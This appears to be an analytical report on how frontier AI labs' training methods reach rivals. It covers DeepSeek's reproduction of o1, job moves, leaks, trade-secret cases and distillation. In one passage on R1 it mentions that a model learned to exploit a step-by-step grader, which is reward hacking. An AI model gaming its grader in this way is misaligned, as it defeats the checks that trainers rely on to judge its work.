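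AlphaFold 3, which also models the other molecules that proteins bind to, is better evidence that secrecy slows copying. DeepMind presented its results in October 2023 with little explanation of the method, and no rival publicly matched them over the next six months. In May 2024 it published a detailed description but withheld the code and weights. The start-up Chai Discovery released a comparable model, Chai-1, four months later, and researchers at MIT released another, Boltz-1, in November. Both teams built on the published description. Rivals might have needed ten months even if DeepMind had published the method in October, but the timing suggests that the description helped them more than the results had.

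### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

The best-documented case of a withheld method is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On 22 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that staff researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery. The discovery came from a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve school-level mathematics.

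Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, adds that Altman had told a summit the day before his dismissal of an advance "in the last couple of weeks". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board's ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023) notes that a source told The Verge the board never received the letter. That account does not dispute that the project existed, and one of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI's chief technology officer had acknowledged the project to staff.

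According to Digital Trends, OpenAI later renamed the project Strawberry and launched a preview of it as o1-preview. The preview launched to paying users on 12 September 2024 (Fortune, 2024), nearly ten months after the first reports of the project.

OpenAI probably spent some of those ten months developing o1, since school arithmetic is much easier than the competition problems that o1-preview could solve.

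OpenAI said that o1 did better with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, and it published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning. It did not disclose the learning algorithm, the underlying model, the practice problems or how it scored the model's attempts. OpenAI researchers had published an obvious clue to the scoring in 2023, in a paper where they trained a second model to grade each step of a solution.

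**What DeepSeek published.** On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights, and explained how it had trained it. In *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the method starts from the company's existing V3 base model. The model writes 16 answers to each question. For a mathematics problem, a program compares each final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 or 0. For code, it runs tests. The training algorithm then scores each answer i against the rest of its group:

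A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the four and less likely to write answers like the twelve. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing, so the questions should be neither too easy nor too hard for it.

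The model is trained without examples of how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps, a first version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its answers grew longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and applied the same reinforcement learning. It then collected about 800,000 good answers, trained on those, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

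*DeepSeek-R1* gives the settings and the number of practice problems of each type. It reports using 147,000 chip-hours, which would cost $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That is about a twentieth of the chip-hours used for V3, and it leaves out staff and earlier experiments. The chip-hour and dollar figures were missing from the January text and were added in the revision that led to Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), which *Nature* published that September.

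DeepSeek's main finding, which it had to work out alone, was that a simple check of the final answer is enough to train the model. The best public clue, OpenAI's 2023 paper, had pointed to grading each step instead. DeepSeek tried that and gave it up because its researchers found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and because the model learned to exploit the grader.

They also had to discover that the method needs a capable model to start from. Their early trials on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful gains on AIME, while models with 32 billion or more improved greatly. A lab that stopped after the small trials would have concluded that the idea did not work. OpenAI could have helped its rivals avoid both detours by publishing a sentence or two.

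DeepSeek did not start from nothing in September 2024, however. It had published the learning algorithm early that year, months before o1 came out.

How far R1 lagged behind o1 depends on which dates one chooses.

| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| First reports of Q*, November 2023 | R1, January 2025 | 14 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | R1-0528, an improved R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | R1, January 2025 | 4 months (130 days) |
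| o1-preview, September 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview, from Alibaba, November 2024 | 2.5 months |
| Full version of o1, December 2024 | R1, January 2025 | 5 weeks |

The four-month figure is the usual one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gets the same 130 days by counting back from R1 to the first closed model that had matched its score on a broad index.

The five-week figure is based on DeepSeek's own comparison. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for the December version of o1, and nearly matched it in competitive programming. But R1 answered 30% of a set of obscure factual questions correctly, against 47% for o1, and did worse on one of two tests of practical software work. On a different set of tests used by Cloutier and colleagues, R1 initially trailed o1 by 12 points and closed the gap only with the May update.

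Other American labs may have been faster than these dates suggest. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025, more than five months after that announcement. If the rumour is true, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in method lasted only about two weeks after it announced o1.

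### Two clocks

A lab's lead consists of a concealment period, from when the lab gets a result until rivals learn that it exists, and a copying period, from then until a rival matches it. Hiding a result's existence lengthens the concealment period, and hiding its method lengthens the copying period.

| Result | Concealment | Copying by the first known rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4 months | 7 months | 11 months |
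| GPT-4 | 7 months | 11 months | 18 months |
| o1 | Up to 10 months | 4 months | Up to 14 months |

For GPT-3, the concealment period is Cottier's estimate of how long OpenAI held back a paper it could have published. The copying times for GPT-4 and o1 are upper limits, because a rival may have had a comparable model before making it public, as DeepMind did with Gopher.

Concealment made up about two-thirds of o1's total. Cottier's study also suggests that a strong rival can gain more from knowing that a result exists than from knowing its details. Cottier guesses that, without OpenAI's papers, no one else would have discovered what GPT-3 showed for another six months (range 1 to 18).

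It is unclear when rivals began trying to copy o1's method, because the Q* story gave them a name and a hint ten months before the release. If they acted on the hint, they had been trying for 14 months by the time R1 appeared, and OpenAI's silence about the details had worked well. If they ignored it, copying took four months or less, and most of OpenAI's lead came from rivals not knowing what to look for.

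There is some evidence both that competitors already knew about the method and that they didn't. Cloutier and colleagues write that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on giving models more time to think. But in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, reports hearing that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors knew about the method. Buck gives no source. If OpenAI did assume this, some of the concealment was unintentional.

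Labs also lose sales through concealment. Buck thinks that competition has made long delays rare and that OpenAI could no longer afford to hold back a leading model for seven months.

A lab can publish a model's results without releasing the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The company published test results about a month after it began using Mythos internally, and later released a related model, Claude Fable, to the public. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that at most 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and Fable's release, compared with 218 days for GPT-4. Rivals therefore learned what was possible well before they could study the released model.

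### How far are these cases comparable?

Followers differed greatly in how much computation they used.

| Original | Follower | Follower's computation relative to the original | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (3 × 10^21 operations) | RoseTTAFold (1.4 × 10^21) | 0.5 | 7 months |
| GPT-3 (3 × 10^23) | Gopher (5 × 10^23) | 1.6 | 7 months |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) | 1.9 | 16 months |
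| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24) | 0.2 | 21 months |
| o1 (about 4 × 10^25) | DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10^24) | 0.1 | 4 months |

The figures for Gopher and V3 use the common approximation of six operations per active parameter per token. The figures for GPT-4 and o1 are estimates from outside OpenAI, and Epoch AI calls its o1 estimate speculative.

Meta and DeepSeek both matched GPT-4 without needing to know how OpenAI had built it. Meta used roughly twice as much computation as OpenAI had, which would have made up for inferior methods. DeepSeek matched GPT-4 five months after Meta with far less computation than OpenAI had used, so by then it must have had better methods than OpenAI had in 2022.

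The cost of an attempt seems to explain the lags better than secrecy does. Meta took two years to replicate GPT-3, which was published, while DeepSeek took four months to replicate o1, which was largely secret. Testing a guess about GPT-4 required a training run that cost tens of millions of dollars, but testing one about o1 was cheap for anyone who already had a good base model, and DeepSeek had just finished its own.

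The number of capable rivals has also grown. In the simple model of leaks and other channels, each rival independently learns a secret at a rate of R per year, so the first of n rivals learns it after 1/(nR) years on average. Ending publication cut R from 4 to 2 in that example. The average wait is 1/16 of a year, or about three weeks, both for four rivals with publication and for eight rivals without it. Secrecy would have doubled each rival's average wait, but the new entrants would have completely hidden that effect in the time until the first rival learned the secret.

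Something like this may explain the quick matches of 2025 and 2026. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests of long tasks such as software work, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had passed it within weeks, too soon for OpenAI to have copied anything, so OpenAI and Anthropic must have been working in parallel. Raschka puts the lag between Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64 days. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, which may have helped Moonshot catch up.

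A fairer comparison would follow one method before and after its publication, with the same rivals throughout. The closest case is R1. DeepSeek needed four months to match o1 without a published method to follow. After DeepSeek published its method for R1, Alibaba took about six weeks to release QwQ-32B, which it described as comparable to R1. The difference is about three months, roughly the simple model's estimate for the effect of ending publication. But Alibaba had been working on reasoning models since at least November 2024, and some of its speed came from that earlier work.

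Labs also choose what to hide, presumably the methods they consider most valuable. Rivals will work hardest to copy those methods, which shortens the lag in the withheld cases, but the methods may also be harder to reproduce, which would lengthen it. Seven cases are too few to show which effect is larger.

Together, the cases make it unlikely that withholding a method has delayed the strongest rivals by years. A delay of a few months fits them well, with longer delays for groups that lack money and experience. But the cases include only secrets that rivals eventually matched. Cloutier and colleagues conclude from similar cases that "nothing stays secret forever", but their data could not have included a method that only one lab has and outsiders have never heard of.

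## Do job moves, leaks and theft carry secrets to rivals?

As far as is publicly known, DeepSeek matched o1 without help from anyone at OpenAI, but other developers have hired people from OpenAI. Thousands of people work at the frontier labs, and they take what they know with them when they change jobs. Some talk about it with friends at other companies, and a few have copied files before leaving.

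### Why researchers can change labs so easily

Most American frontier labs have their headquarters in or near San Francisco, so California law governs most of these moves. It lets a researcher leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic within days. In much of the world, an employer can ask a new employee to sign a non-compete clause, a promise not to work for a competitor for some months or years after leaving. California has refused to enforce such promises since 1872, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business. Its supreme court rejected even narrowly drawn ones in 2008, and since January 2024 another law has extended the ban to contracts signed in other states.

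The rule seems to increase job moves in computing. The economists Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found in 2006 that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than their counterparts in other states. Rates were similarly high elsewhere in California, which suggests that state law contributed. Outside the computer industry, Californians changed employers no more often than workers in other states.

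Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using paid non-competes to keep some of its London staff from joining rivals for six months, or a year for senior researchers. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a researcher who waits a year arrives knowing methods a third as efficient as the latest ones at their old lab. DeepMind was also delaying its "strategic" papers by six months at the time, so rivals could learn about some methods from a paper at least as early as from a new hire.

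In California, labs have to rely on trade secret law instead. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The law forbids stealing it or using it in breach of a duty of confidence. But rivals are allowed to work out the same thing independently or by taking a product apart. Employees also keep their general knowledge, skill and experience when they leave, even if their old employer paid for them.

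Trade secret law protects labs' documents and code fairly well, but it gives very little protection to tacit knowledge. In principle, a secret that someone has memorised has the same protection as one in a file, but it is much harder to prove that anyone has used it. Copying a file usually leaves a trace in a company's logs. A researcher who has spent two years learning which training runs fail will not propose those runs at the next lab, and this leaves no evidence for an outsider to find. Federal law also prevents judges from blocking a new job merely because of what the person knows.

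### Who has moved

No official count of these moves exists. Reporters hear about the prominent ones, and investors and recruiters estimate the rest from online profiles.

All eight researchers who wrote Google's 2017 transformer paper had left the company by 2023, most of them to start companies such as Cohere and Character.AI. One of them, Noam Shazeer, returned in 2024 under a deal that the Wall Street Journal valued at $2.7 billion. The most important departure from OpenAI was the group that founded Anthropic in 2021. It included Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's research, and Tom Brown, first author on the GPT-3 paper. Anyone could read that paper, but few people had trained a model of that size. Anthropic had such people from its first day. Cottier named the shortage of them as one reason other groups took so long to match GPT-3.

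In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated from career data that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse, and engineers at DeepMind nearly 11 times as likely. Anthropic still employed 80% of its hires after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. At those rates, between a tenth and a fifth of a lab's staff leave each year.

A few people have passed through several labs in quick succession. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led much of its work on reinforcement learning, joined Anthropic in August 2024 and left six months later for Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. In January 2026 three members of Thinking Machines' founding team, including Barret Zoph, returned to OpenAI. WIRED reported an allegation, which it could not verify, that Zoph had shared confidential information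 with competitors. OpenAI told its staff that it did not share Thinking Machines' concerns.

Researchers also move to Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead AI research. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist that December. Both moves were lawful and public.

Job moves spread a secret faster when more people know it. Suppose a tenth of a lab's staff leave each year and a third of those go to a rival frontier lab. If 30 people know how to implement a method, one of them joins a rival each year on average. The headcounts are invented, and the larger groups in the table know less.

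| What they know | People who know it | Average wait until one joins a rival | The same, if one in ten tells the new employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to implement the method | 30 | 12 months | 10 years |
| How to use it in their own work | 200 | 8 weeks | 18 months |
| That it exists and roughly how it works | 1,000 | 11 days | 4 months |

The general idea behind an algorithmic advance gets out in days or months, even if most departing employees are discreet. The details may stay secret until they are no longer useful. After o1 came out, the general idea was most of what DeepSeek needed, so a lab that protects only its implementation may still lose much of its lead.

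These are the waits until the first rival learns a secret, and any particular rival would wait longer. A lab that hires far more staff from its rivals than it loses to them, as Anthropic apparently did in 2025, also learns more of their secrets than they learn of its own.

### Meta's hires as a test

Meta's 2025 recruitment drive is the closest thing to an experiment on job moves. That April, Meta released Llama 4, which disappointed many users. A version Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second on LMArena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, but the version the public could download ranked 32nd. Meta had plenty of chips, and DeepSeek's recipe for a reasoning model had been public since January.

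In June Meta bought 49% of the data company Scale AI for $14.3 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Sam Altman said that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although a Meta executive disputed that such offers were widespread. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, named 11 recruits, seven of them from OpenAI, in a memo to staff that several outlets published.

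Meta's recruits knew a great deal about methods that their former employers had withheld. Zuckerberg credited Trapit Bansal with pioneering work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning for written reasoning, the central method in o1. Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of Meta's new unit, had helped to create GPT-4. Jack Rae had led DeepMind's work on Gopher and later on pretraining for Gemini.

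Meta released the new unit's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked it behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta said its new pretraining methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a tenfold gain takes about two years, but Meta made it in one. We would expect such a fast gain if the recruits had brought their old employers' methods with them.

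Meta's gain could have other explanations. Llama 4 was a poor model for its cost, so some of the gain may have come from correcting Meta's own mistakes. Meta's capital spending rose from $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, which would have improved the newer model's rank, though not its efficiency. DeepSeek and Alibaba published useful methods throughout 2025. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was training on the outputs of other companies' open-weight models, including Alibaba's. Good researchers who knew no secrets might also have achieved much the same gain.

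Before the hiring, Meta had money, chips and a published recipe, but it had not released a reasoning model to rival o1. Nine months after hiring people who had built such models, it had one close to the frontier. This suggests that the main thing Meta had lacked was experience, which a rival's papers would have only partly supplied. It also suggests that hiring has limits, since Meta recruited from three of the best labs in the world and drew closer to them without passing them.

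### What the courts have allowed

AI companies have turned to trade secret suits as competition for staff has grown. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers think companies file these suits partly because other kinds of intellectual property do little to protect their technology.

The clearest ruling so far went against Elon Musk's xAI, which had lost staff to OpenAI. In August 2025 xAI sued a former researcher, Xuechen Li, alleging that Li had admitted taking secrets about its Grok models to bring to OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI as well, but Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case in February 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026), Lin found that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged anyone to steal, or that its former employees used stolen secrets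 in their new jobs.

xAI tried again in March, this time with details of how OpenAI had recruited Li. Lin dismissed that version in June and did not let xAI amend it again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) gives the reasoning: an employer who asks a new hire about past work is not encouraging theft, because otherwise any job interview could lead to a lawsuit. So a lab may ask candidates what they have worked on, and the candidates must judge how much they can say. Neither ruling settles whether any of xAI's methods reached OpenAI, since Lin dismissed the case before the two sides had to exchange evidence.

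In a larger dispute over consumer devices, Apple sued in July 2026, accusing OpenAI and two former Apple employees of taking secrets for OpenAI's planned hardware. OpenAI denies this. *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI promised not to use the disputed material while the case continues and to collect copies of the data on 14 employees' devices.

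In November OpenAI countersued, alleging that an Apple employee joined OpenAI for six months, saw its plans for future devices and then returned to Apple. Apple denies using that person to obtain secrets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) also reports that, by OpenAI's count, 400 people have left Apple for OpenAI. Neither company accuses the other of taking a training method. But the case shows that a suit can make a rival search its own staff's devices, which gives people a strong reason not to carry files but much less reason to keep quiet about what they remember.

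### What is an insider's knowledge worth?

In May 2026 Buck, the Redwood Research writer who described OpenAI's secrecy about reasoning models, estimated how useful inside knowledge would be to a safety researcher. By this estimate, joining a frontier lab and learning what its staff know would be as useful as staying outside and seeing everything that outsiders will know 2.5 months from now.

Buck reached this figure by judging how much more insiders knew than outsiders about safety practice, model capabilities and algorithms. The insiders' advantage seemed largest for safety practice, such as how labs train a model's character and how their managers respond to warning signs. It was smaller for capabilities, because labs now release most models soon after finishing them, and historically smallest for algorithms. Staff at AI companies whom Buck asked gave a similar median figure, but Buck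 did not conduct a proper survey.

The 2.5 months is therefore an informed person's judgement, and its baseline is what Buck already knows as an outsider. He talks to lab researchers constantly and hears many of the rumours, so an ordinary reader of the news would gain more by joining a lab than he would.

Buck asked what helps to make AI safe, so gave little weight to training settings or the mixture of training data, but a rival's engineers would want exactly those things. Nobody has estimated the advantage a rival would gain. If it were also 2.5 months across all methods, it would be equivalent to having about 1.26 times the computation, assuming a threefold improvement each year.

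Buck thinks, for example, that OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that simply scaling up reinforcement learning for agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) would not bring enormous gains. Researchers seldom publish such disappointing results, but someone who changes jobs can describe one in a sentence and save the new employer months of work.

Buck also describes first-hand how secrets travel without anyone changing jobs. Researchers have occasionally volunteered what looked like important proprietary information, and some labs follow rumours about their competitors so closely that friends at one lab are a good source of gossip about another. This is one person's experience with acquaintances in and around San Francisco, so it is weak evidence of how much reaches labs in Beijing or Hangzhou. It suggests, though, that the American labs have a fair idea of what the others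 are working on.

### What leaks have given away

The best-known leak of a frontier model's design concerned GPT-4. In June 2023, three months after OpenAI had declined to describe the model, the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that it combined eight networks. In July, SemiAnalysis published a much fuller account, describing GPT-4 as a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters in 16 expert networks, two of which processed each token. OpenAI had supposedly trained it on 13 trillion tokens, using about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days.

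OpenAI has never confirmed these figures, but they fit together. About 280 billion parameters would be active for each token, and at six operations per active parameter per token, the training run would need

6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 operations.

That number of A100s, running at about a third of their top speed, would perform roughly as many operations in 95 days.

A rival who believed the account learned how large a training run to plan and that a mixture of experts worked at that scale. Google researchers had published the basic design years earlier, so the main news was that OpenAI had committed to it and succeeded. Mistral released an open-weight mixture of experts in December 2023, and DeepSeek published one a month later. The leak may have encouraged either company, although both could have worked from public papers.

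Meta did not follow the leaked design at first. Its engineers had a year to study the account before they released Llama 3.1 405B, but they still chose a dense network, in which every parameter processes every token, because they expected it to be more stable to train. The leak described what OpenAI had reportedly built, but not how OpenAI had kept it stable. It may have saved rivals time in deciding what to try, while leaving them most of the work of making it succeed.

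In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally revealed far more detail when a packaging mistake put the readable source code of Claude Code, its programming agent, on a public software registry. Outsiders copied the code, about 500,000 lines, within hours and soon began rewriting it in other programming languages. The code showed how Anthropic instructs the model, manages its memory during long tasks and gives it tools. It also revealed several unannounced features.

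RAND's definition of algorithmic insights includes software of this kind, which can make the same model considerably more useful. A competitor could copy the techniques that day. But the code contained no model weights or explanation of how Anthropic trains Claude. OpenAI and Google had already published the code of their own programming agents, so their engineers probably had less to learn from it than a newcomer would.

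Labs have also fired people for leaking, but the known cases seldom involve training methods. Meta fired about 20 employees in early 2025 after leaks to the press about internal meetings and plans. OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to The Information. Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he sent to three outside researchers for comment. A competitor would have learned little about building a better model from such a document.

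### Two thefts

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's managers told staff and the board in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

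Discussions among researchers can be more useful than finished code, because people explain why they made a choice and what went wrong. No public evidence shows that any of the discussions stolen from OpenAI reached a competitor. The theft did not become public for more than a year, so other labs may have had similar intrusions that they have never disclosed.

Much more is known about Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal account. According to the indictment, he pasted material into the notes application on a company laptop and converted the notes to PDF files, which helped him avoid detection. While Ding was in China, another employee scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work.

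The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes trial evidence that Ding was planning a new career in China. By June 2022 he was discussing becoming chief technology officer at a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He resigned in December 2023, less than two weeks after downloading the files to his own computer.

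In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would. Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

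Ding's sentence was light: a day less than one year in prison, two years of supervision, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The American government took a more serious view than the judge, imposing sanctions in October on five Chinese entities linked to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

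The documents described the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that lets thousands of chips work together, and a specialised network card. They would have been valuable to a company able to use them, but they did not explain how to train a better model. Most of the material concerned hardware, which doesn't usually count as an algorithmic insight, although the coordinating software comes close.

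Ding did not get far with the documents he took from Google. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) summarises a filing in which defence lawyers cited Chhabria's finding that he never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his company started. He had two thousand pages of Google's plans, but lacked the money, factories and several hundred colleagues that Google had needed to carry them out. However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who cannot use an insight may still sell it to a company that can.

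### How badly guarded are the labs' secrets?

Aschenbrenner, who had warned OpenAI's board about the company's security after the 2023 intrusion, thinks a competent spy would have had little trouble stealing the labs' secrets. In June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him, he published the essay series *Situational Awareness*, which compares the labs' methods to nuclear secrets. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and that people could learn them at San Francisco parties or by looking through office windows. He predicted that the labs would leak the key breakthroughs for human-level AI to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months.

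Aschenbrenner's description deserves some weight because he had worked inside one of these labs, but he wrote it after a bitter departure and was arguing for a much larger government role. RAND's study supports part of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 AI and security specialists, half of them at a San Francisco workshop in May 2025, and identified 44 ways an outsider might obtain a lab's insights. The specialists considered routes that depend on people, including careless conversation and former employees, highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the best-equipped governments. They worried about these routes more than about any technical attack.

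Those ratings describe what an attacker could do. The specialists voted on whether each route was feasible, and RAND turned the votes into a five-point scale. RAND did not count actual losses or estimate what a stolen insight would be worth.

There is much less evidence of damage. There appears to be no publicly known case in which a stolen training method closed a gap between two labs. The 2023 hacker took researchers' discussions, with no known result, and Ding took mostly hardware designs and built nothing. But a successful theft would probably stay hidden, because the thief has good reason to conceal it, the victim may never notice, and a rival using a stolen method looks the same as one that found it independently. The cases that reach court also tend to involve careless thieves, so Ding's failure is a poor guide to what a government's intelligence service could achieve.

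Aschenbrenner's argument offers an indirect test of whether secrets leak. He expected that, unless their secrets leaked, the leading American labs would pull far ahead once they stopped publishing, with an advantage worth ten or even a hundred times the computation. His 24 months ended in June 2026. By then Kimi K2.6 had passed a leading American model after less than five months. That would be unlikely if the labs had kept so large an advantage, so either the secrets leaked or they were worth less than he thought.

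The history of R1 favours the second explanation, at least for reasoning models. DeepSeek first tried step-by-step grading and small models, which it would have had no reason to do if it had OpenAI's notes. It could have made up those early attempts to hide a theft, but other labs later used its published recipe successfully without anything further from OpenAI. This evidence covers only one method and one company, so it cannot rule out theft elsewhere.

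Aschenbrenner also argued that labs could protect their methods if they chose to. He guessed that only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough, and he pointed to trading firms such as Jane Street, which keep profitable strategies secret even though an employee could explain them to a competitor in an hour. Yet Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium in 2024, alleging that two traders who moved there had taken a strategy with them. The companies settled that December. Many other trading firms pay departing employees to stay out of the business for a year or more, but a lab in California cannot force its researchers to stay out.

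## What can a rival learn from the product itself?

Anyone who pays to use a closed model can study it without inside contacts at the company. The model's existence shows that a result is possible, and its speed, price and behaviour give clues to how the company achieved it. A rival can also train its own model on the closed model's answers.

Knowing that a result was possible helped the labs that followed GPT-3, and probably those that followed o1. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab makes a breakthrough, others realise they can do it too and try harder. A lab cannot sell a product without revealing that the result is possible, but it has some control over the clues and answers that rivals can get from the product.

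### Clues in speed, price and behaviour

A rival can estimate a model's size from its speed, because a computer has to read the model's active parameters from memory to write each token. If the chips behind a service can read 20 trillion bytes a second and the model writes 100 tokens a second, the chips can read at most 200 billion bytes per token. At one byte per parameter, that limits the model to 200 billion active parameters. Epoch AI also uses speed as a guide to size, and thinks it plausible that OpenAI's "mini" models have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI made them from. The estimate fails if the company uses speculative decoding, because the large model then checks several tokens each time the computer reads its parameters. Price is a weaker clue, since a company may sell at a loss or at a large profit.

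OpenAI's o1 took longer on harder problems, and OpenAI billed for its hidden reasoning by the token, so customers knew how much reasoning the model did. A rival could infer that OpenAI had trained the model to reason at length before answering, but not how OpenAI had trained it.

A training trick that only saves computation leaves no such trace. If a lab finds a better way to adjust a model's parameters and needs 30% less computation to reach the same loss, the model looks like one that a less efficient lab trained for longer. Outsiders can't tell whether the lab has a better learning method, cleaner text or a bigger budget, so they don't know which to look for. Secrecy therefore protects efficiency gains better than it protects new ways of working that show in the product.

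A model's writing style can give clues to its training data. Analysts arrange models in a family tree based on the words and phrases they overuse. Epoch AI notes that such a tree could mean DeepSeek switched from training on text from OpenAI's models to text from Google's Gemini, but it is unsure how much weight to give this evidence. It has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on text from DeepSeek's models.

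### How distillation copies an ability

In distillation, developers choose an ability they want their model to have, such as solving mathematics problems or writing code, and ask a stronger model, the "teacher", many questions that require it. They discard the bad answers, for example by checking the final number or running the code. They then train their own model, the "student", to predict the remaining answers token by token, as it learned to predict text in pretraining.

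When Google researchers introduced the technique in 2015, the student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities. If the teacher gives each possible next token w a probability p(w), and the student gives it q(w), training reduces

−Σ p(w) log q(w).

Suppose the teacher assigns a 60% probability to "flu" as the next word, 30% to "cold" and 10% to "allergy". A student trained on these probabilities learns all three from one example. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that a company distilling its own model can use these probabilities, or even the teacher's internal activity. A customer usually sees only the word the teacher produced. If that word is "flu", the training reduces −log q("flu") instead, and the student would need many answers to the same question to learn that "cold" was a reasonable alternative.

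Even so, a modest number of answers can be useful. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Their paper appeared in November 2024, two months after OpenAI launched o1-preview. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

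A student model depends on its teacher because the teacher's answers show what a good solution looks like, but not how the teacher learned to produce one. DeepSeek could not have learned from o1's answers that checking the final answer works better than grading each step, or that small models would fail to improve. A company that distils an ability may still not know how to improve it beyond the teacher's level.

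Rivals can also use a strong model as a grader. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a set of criteria. A student model trained on those scores could learn from its own attempts instead of only imitating Claude's text, though it would still depend on Claude's judgement.

### How much does distillation save?

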